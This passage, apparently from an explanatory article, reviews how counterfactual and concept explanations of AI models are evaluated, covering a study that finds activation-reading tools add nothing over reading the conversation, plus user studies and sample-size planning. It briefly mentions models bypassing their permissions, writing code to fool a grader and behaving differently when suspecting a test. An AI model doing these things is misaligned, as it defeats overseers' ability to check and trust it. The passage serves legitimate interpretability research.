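4. Have a judge model score how well the experiments support the explanation.

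A user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake. When the investigator renamed the inputs to "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code unchanged, one of 30 responses contained such a mistake. Gemma apparently relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of working through the arithmetic.

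Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured results of the edits as the answer key. For each edit, they form a claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points, and false if it moved it by at most 15. They drop the cases in between, because chance alone can easily shift a rate based on 30 responses by about 10 points. The false claims are still plausible, since the investigator thought each one worth testing.

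### No gain over reading the conversation

The researchers used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations: a sparse autoencoder with a description of each unit, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and an *activation oracle*, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

A second language model, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true, either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of a tool. The score is the chance that it gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

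| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when the predictor could use the tools more often. The researchers had removed claims with vague causes or careless edits. Removing them might have favoured a predictor that only reads, but putting them back made no difference. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, but it found none.

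The tools changed the predictor's answers, but made them worse about as often as better. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions at that word were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that the default setting didn't matter. But when the investigator changed the setting, Gemma stopped looking up "xqc".

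Such descriptions usually included the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. Of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, only three had an NLA description stating that the relevant part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Vaguer hints were more common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation. Access to the NLA mostly made Opus more likely to answer "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

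The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to keep a secret and an auditor had to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools helped because the secret appears in the activations but not in the prompt. In ordinary use, the cause of a model's behavior is usually in the prompt, where anyone can read it.

They also doubt that the tools are much better for suggesting explanations than for checking them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used the NLA to explain four puzzling behaviours, including the Russian reply to an English message. Given only a description of each behaviour, two older Claude models named the same cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes and may have hinted at them.

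### How far the negative result reaches

The researchers did not let the predictor edit the prompt or the activations, because that would mean running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result therefore applies to the common practice of reading a description of the activations and concluding that a concept in it caused the behaviour. It is not evidence against activation edits, such as replacing "spider" with "ant".

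Developers can see the result of an edit by trying it, so they turn to these tools when they can't think of a clean edit, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues say such cases may suit the tools better, because most of the behaviours CHIVE found were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A model that writes code to fool its grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly. The researchers still find it discouraging that the tools failed on the easy cases.

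Some reports on new models describe what a model believed, for instance that it thought bypassing its permissions was legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed them had it thought this illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. They advise treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive until someone tests them with an edit. The NLA is Anthropic's own tool, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

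### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, with about 37,000 and 40,000 examples respectively, to predict whether a given edit would change a response the model had just written. Both became much better at this, including on kinds of prompts they hadn't trained on. On new behaviours, they scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. They also got better at predicting whether they would have answered differently without a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, although their training included no task of that kind.

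This looks like a remedy for the problem Mayne and colleagues found, that language models predict their own answers poorly. But the models don't seem to have learned to introspect. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. An earlier study of the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction in a narrower test with planted hints, so the question is still open.

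Training the models to explain their behaviour in free text worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they often included specific, confident counterfactuals that were wrong.

### A test procedure

Suppose a method returns the explanation "If the service had been good, this review would have got four stars instead of two". A reasonable test has five steps.

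1. **Write down the prediction.** Record the expected rating before running anything, along with how large a change would count as success. Decide as well which other concepts may change because the service causes them.
2. **Rerun the original model.** Run it on both versions of the review, with the same precautions as for Dr. Ahn's biography. A bottleneck model, an imitation or a set of edited activations can't stand in for it.
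3. **Check that the other concepts stayed fixed.** Here these include the food, prices and atmosphere. If the food now sounds better too, repair the edit and repeat the run.
4. **Compare with random concepts.** Make edits of about the same length to things the explanation doesn't mention, such as the parking or the day of the visit. If these move the rating as much, the model may be reacting to almost any rewriting. For a concept vector, use random directions of the same length and the random-network control.
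5. **Report the failures.** Count the reviews for which the method found no explanation and the edits that nobody could repair. If 100 reviews yield 60 explanations and 45 of these pass, the method succeeded for 45% of the reviews, although 75% of its explanations were true.

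## Testing whether people can use the explanation

An explanation can pass all five of these tests and still be no use to its reader. Studies of how people respond to explanations measure four things: whether participants like an explanation, feel they understand the model, can predict its output on new cases, and can find a fault the researchers planted in the model.

The first two can improve while the others don't. Suppose the mole network relies on rulers, but a poor method gives doctors the irregular border as the reason for "malignant". The doctors will probably like this explanation, because it agrees with their training, and feel that they understand the network. But they will wrongly predict "benign" for a smooth mole beside a ruler, and none of them will report that the network relies on rulers.

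*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) describes an earlier study of a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Participants who saw rules contrasting the app's advice with an alternative said they understood the app better than participants who saw no explanation. But they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow that advice even when it was wrong.

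### What ratings can show

Researchers have tested few counterfactual methods on users. In a 2021 survey of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, Mark Keane and colleagues found that 31% included some kind of user study, 21% tested a specific method on users, and about 7% compared methods. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) still relied on this survey.

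Many of the studies that involve people collect ratings. For CounterEval, a dataset introduced in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), 206 people rated 30 counterfactual explanations for satisfaction, trust, feasibility and five other qualities. Satisfaction averaged 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 6, and all the other ratings correlated positively with it. According to *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), the researchers had altered some explanations to widen the range of quality. The ratings can help predict which explanations people will like, but they don't measure which ones help people, because participants only rated the explanations and didn't have to use them.

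Newer studies have the same limitation. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated counterfactuals for tabular data on questions such as whether the explanation was satisfying. *iFlip* (2026), which proposes a way to generate counterfactual texts, had three people rate the results for ten news articles. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), participants chose between counterfactual and causal explanations of what a smart home had done. The researchers had told them that every explanation was correct, so their choices couldn't depend on accuracy.

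### Learning a system from counterfactuals

Warren and colleagues measured both ratings and performance. They showed 127 people an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It used the person's gender, weight, number of drinks, drinking time, and whether they had eaten. Participants guessed the app's answer in 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each guess. One group also read a counterfactual, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group read a cause ("because he drank 4 units"), and a third read only the outcome. All three groups then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

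| Group | Correct answers, both rounds | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Cause | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People who read counterfactuals predicted the app's behavior more accurately than people who read no explanation, but by less than five percentage points, on a task where guessing would give about 50%. This difference was statistically significant, but people who read causes did not differ significantly from either group. Causes received the lowest ratings, although people who read them predicted the app's behavior at least as well as people who read no explanation, so ratings would have been a poor guide to accuracy.

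Participants did better when a case depended on gender or a full stomach than when it depended on weight, drinks or time, and they improved with practice only on those first two features. This was true whichever explanation they read, so it isn't evidence that counterfactuals in particular work better with categories. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of possible values may matter more than the type of feature, since gender had two values in their cases and drinking time had 60. If the same holds for images, "without the dark rim" should be easier to learn from than "with 0.4 less irregularity". According to *Designing User-Centric Metrics*, counterfactuals improved predictions more than causal explanations did in two later experiments by Warren and others, with more than 330 participants.

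Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) used a game to test whether counterfactual explanations help people learn in *Let's go to the Alien Zoo*. Players fed a pack of aliens for 12 rounds, choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model's output determined how much the pack grew or shrank. After every second round, all players saw a summary of their last two choices, and half of them also saw what choices would have given a better result.

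In the first experiment, the growth of a player's alien pack depended on three plants. By the last round, every player without counterfactuals was down to two aliens, the lowest number possible. Players with counterfactuals had significantly larger packs from the ninth round on, and were also better at naming the plants that mattered. In the second experiment, growth depended on only two plants. Players with counterfactuals again had larger packs and found their feedback more helpful, but they were no better than the others at naming the relevant plants.

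The second result could be due to copying, because each counterfactual is a better meal that a player can repeat and do well without working out the rule. The question about the plants is therefore the better test for an auditor, who has to know which features the model uses. But each experiment had only about 40 usable participants, so a small gain in knowledge could easily have gone unnoticed.

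### Counterfactual images against plain examples

The usual alternative to an explanation is looking at the model's outputs for a range of inputs. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether counterfactual images or discovered concepts work better than this.

The researchers invented two animals made of blocks. "Peeky" has one pair of legs pulled inwards, and "Stretchy" has them pushed outwards. In pictures where the legs were in between and the animal could be either, they made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue. They also gave rounder blocks to Stretchies whose legs were clearly pushed outwards. They then changed one attribute at a time to see what their trained network relied on. Leg position had the largest effect, followed by colour and block shape. Changes to the background or the animal's posture sometimes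 flipped the predicted label, but in no consistent direction.

The researchers assigned 240 people at random to one of three displays, each with the same number of pictures:

- Plain examples were 50 pictures in five columns, sorted from those the network was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies.
- Counterfactuals were rows of pictures in which one animal gradually changed until its label flipped.
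- Concepts came from a factorisation of the network's activations. Each of the five concepts had two rows of five pictures, with the matching region highlighted.

Participants watched tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests, and then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers showed that they had copied text or badly misunderstood the task. The table shows how many of the remaining 192 were right.

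| Attribute | Plain examples | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than plain examples. They did help people find the colour bias, which was hard to see in the sorted pictures and is the kind of fault one would want an explanation for. But they also made people more likely to think, wrongly, that the background mattered. The counterfactual images changed the background very slightly, and 12 of the 21 participants who mentioned this change took it as evidence that the network used the background. They made this mistake even though the network was invertible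 and could turn altered activations back into a picture exactly, without a separate generator.

People who saw concepts did worse than guessing on every attribute, so the display seems to have misled them. Many expected the highlighting to cover only the relevant part, such as the legs, but it often covered the whole animal. An animal's colour, shape and posture all occupy the same pixels, so no highlighted region can separate them. Sixt and colleagues had expected this weakness.

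I don't think this result counts much against concept counterfactuals, because the concepts had no names and even the five chosen for display correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34). A sentence such as "if the animal had been bluer, the label would have been Peeky" separates colour from shape, as do the medical terms that physicians used for altered skin images. Sixt and colleagues conclude more generally that researchers should test any explanation technique on users, and they want counterfactual methods that alter only the relevant attributes.

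### Which concepts, and how many

Named concepts can fail users in other ways. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) identified three problems with explanations that list concepts with weights. One explanation they studied used 37 concepts to explain the label "bedroom".

The explanation depends on the photographs used to define the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two labelled collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Concept vectors for the same word also pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 across 32 concepts, although the vectors detected their concepts well within each collection. X-ray vectors from different datasets had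 similarly low agreement. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using photographs that resemble the model's training data, which for the mole network would mean similar cameras and patients.

Many concepts are also harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a network's activations and scored them on how well they ranked pictures containing a given concept or class above the rest. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. In one explanation of "bathroom", all five concepts, including toilet and bathtub, were harder to learn than "bathroom". The researchers doubt that a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets if toilets are harder to learn, and they argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are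 easy to learn.

That seems too strict. Suppose a network has three independent clues that a room is a bathroom, each right 80% of the time. A majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time, so a class can be easier to recognise than any of the clues to it. A low score is still a good reason to test the concept with an edit before showing it to anyone.

The third problem is the number of concepts. The researchers asked 125 people on Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to look at ten photographs and tick the concepts they could see in each, from a list of 8, 16 or 32. Software added up the weights of the ticked concepts to score each of four scenes. Another group saw example pictures of each scene instead.

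| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Scene predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. For the concept groups, the "prediction" was the scene with the highest score. The researchers used only photographs for which the true concepts give the network's label, so anyone who ticked every box correctly would have scored 100%. The last column therefore shows how much people's mistakes in recognising concepts reduced their scores, not whether they had learned anything about the network.

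Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32 concepts. The evidence for this limit is mostly people's stated preferences. When asked, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64, but nobody had to work with more than 32. People took more than twice as long with 32 concepts as with 8 and predicted no better, so I would aim for 8 or fewer. Concept counterfactuals have an advantage here, because the search can cover hundreds of concepts while the reader sees only the two or three that changed.

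### How people edit misclassified images

The counterfactuals people create might show what they want from machine-generated ones. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misread. They told the students the correct label for each image and asked them to edit the image to help the program label it correctly. They asked half of the students to make the smallest possible change. Five more people edited 30 misread doodles.

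The researchers compared these edits with those of four methods, including Wachter and colleagues' method. Three of the four changed the digits less than people did, even when people were asked for the smallest change. People's results also looked more like typical examples of the correct digit. When the network mistook a doodle of a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades. For the same doodle, three of the methods made hard-to-see changes to a few pixels, and the fourth found no answer.

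Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals that resemble typical members of the other class. But the students couldn't run the network, so they couldn't tell how small a change would be enough, and drawing a clear 5 was the safest way to get the label "5". The researchers also averaged everyone's edits of an image before comparing them with the machine's, which may have made the edits look more typical. The experiment supports using concepts, because it shows that people think in parts such as rotor blades, but it doesn't show that larger changes help anyone understand a network. Larger changes also make it harder to tell which change mattered.

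### A minimal study

A study of concept counterfactuals for the mole network could be fairly simple.

1. **Plant a fault.** Train the network on photographs in which rulers appear mostly beside malignant moles. Then add and remove rulers to confirm that it relies on them.
2. **Compare with plain examples.** Assign people at random to see either counterfactuals or the same number of photographs sorted by the network's output. The RACCER and AlphaZero studies had no such group.
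3. **Ask for predictions on new cases.** Take the explanations away and include smooth moles with rulers and irregular ones without. People who missed the fault will usually get these wrong.
4. **Ask what the network relies on.** Offer a list that includes things it ignores, or someone who ticks everything will get a perfect score. Collect ratings as well, but don't use them as the main result.
5. **Calculate the sample size.** Do this before recruiting anyone, and publish the planned analysis in advance, as Sixt and colleagues did.

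For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is

n = 7.84 × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

Here n is the number of people per group, d is the smallest difference worth detecting, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the scores in the two groups. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d at the usual 5% significance level. If a share p of a group answers a yes-or-no question correctly, s² for that group is p(1 − p).

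Suppose 59% of people find the ruler with plain examples and 82% with counterfactuals, about the same percentages as for the colour bias in the block animals. The formula gives 58 people per group. If counterfactuals raised the share only to 69%, the study would need 358 per group. Sixt and colleagues excluded a fifth of their completed responses. At that rate, a team would need to recruit about 73 people per group to have 58 usable participants.

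*For Better or Worse* (2023), another study that used the alien game, planned for 40 people per group to detect a medium-sized effect. Groups of that size are too small to detect some of the differences reported here. Warren and colleagues had just over 40 people per group, but given the averages and standard deviations they found, they would have needed about 235 to confirm the gap of about two percentage points between counterfactuals and causes. Their result therefore doesn't show which of the two works better. Delaney and colleagues describe a much weaker test of the CoCoX method that divided 20 experts among ten groups. The favourable result for experts came from two people who judged five images each.

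Sixt and colleagues estimated that comparing one kind of explanation with their plain examples would cost about £1,400 with participants recruited online. Dermatologists would cost far more and be harder to recruit, so a team could first test the design on lay people, using invented animals that anyone can learn to recognise in a few minutes.
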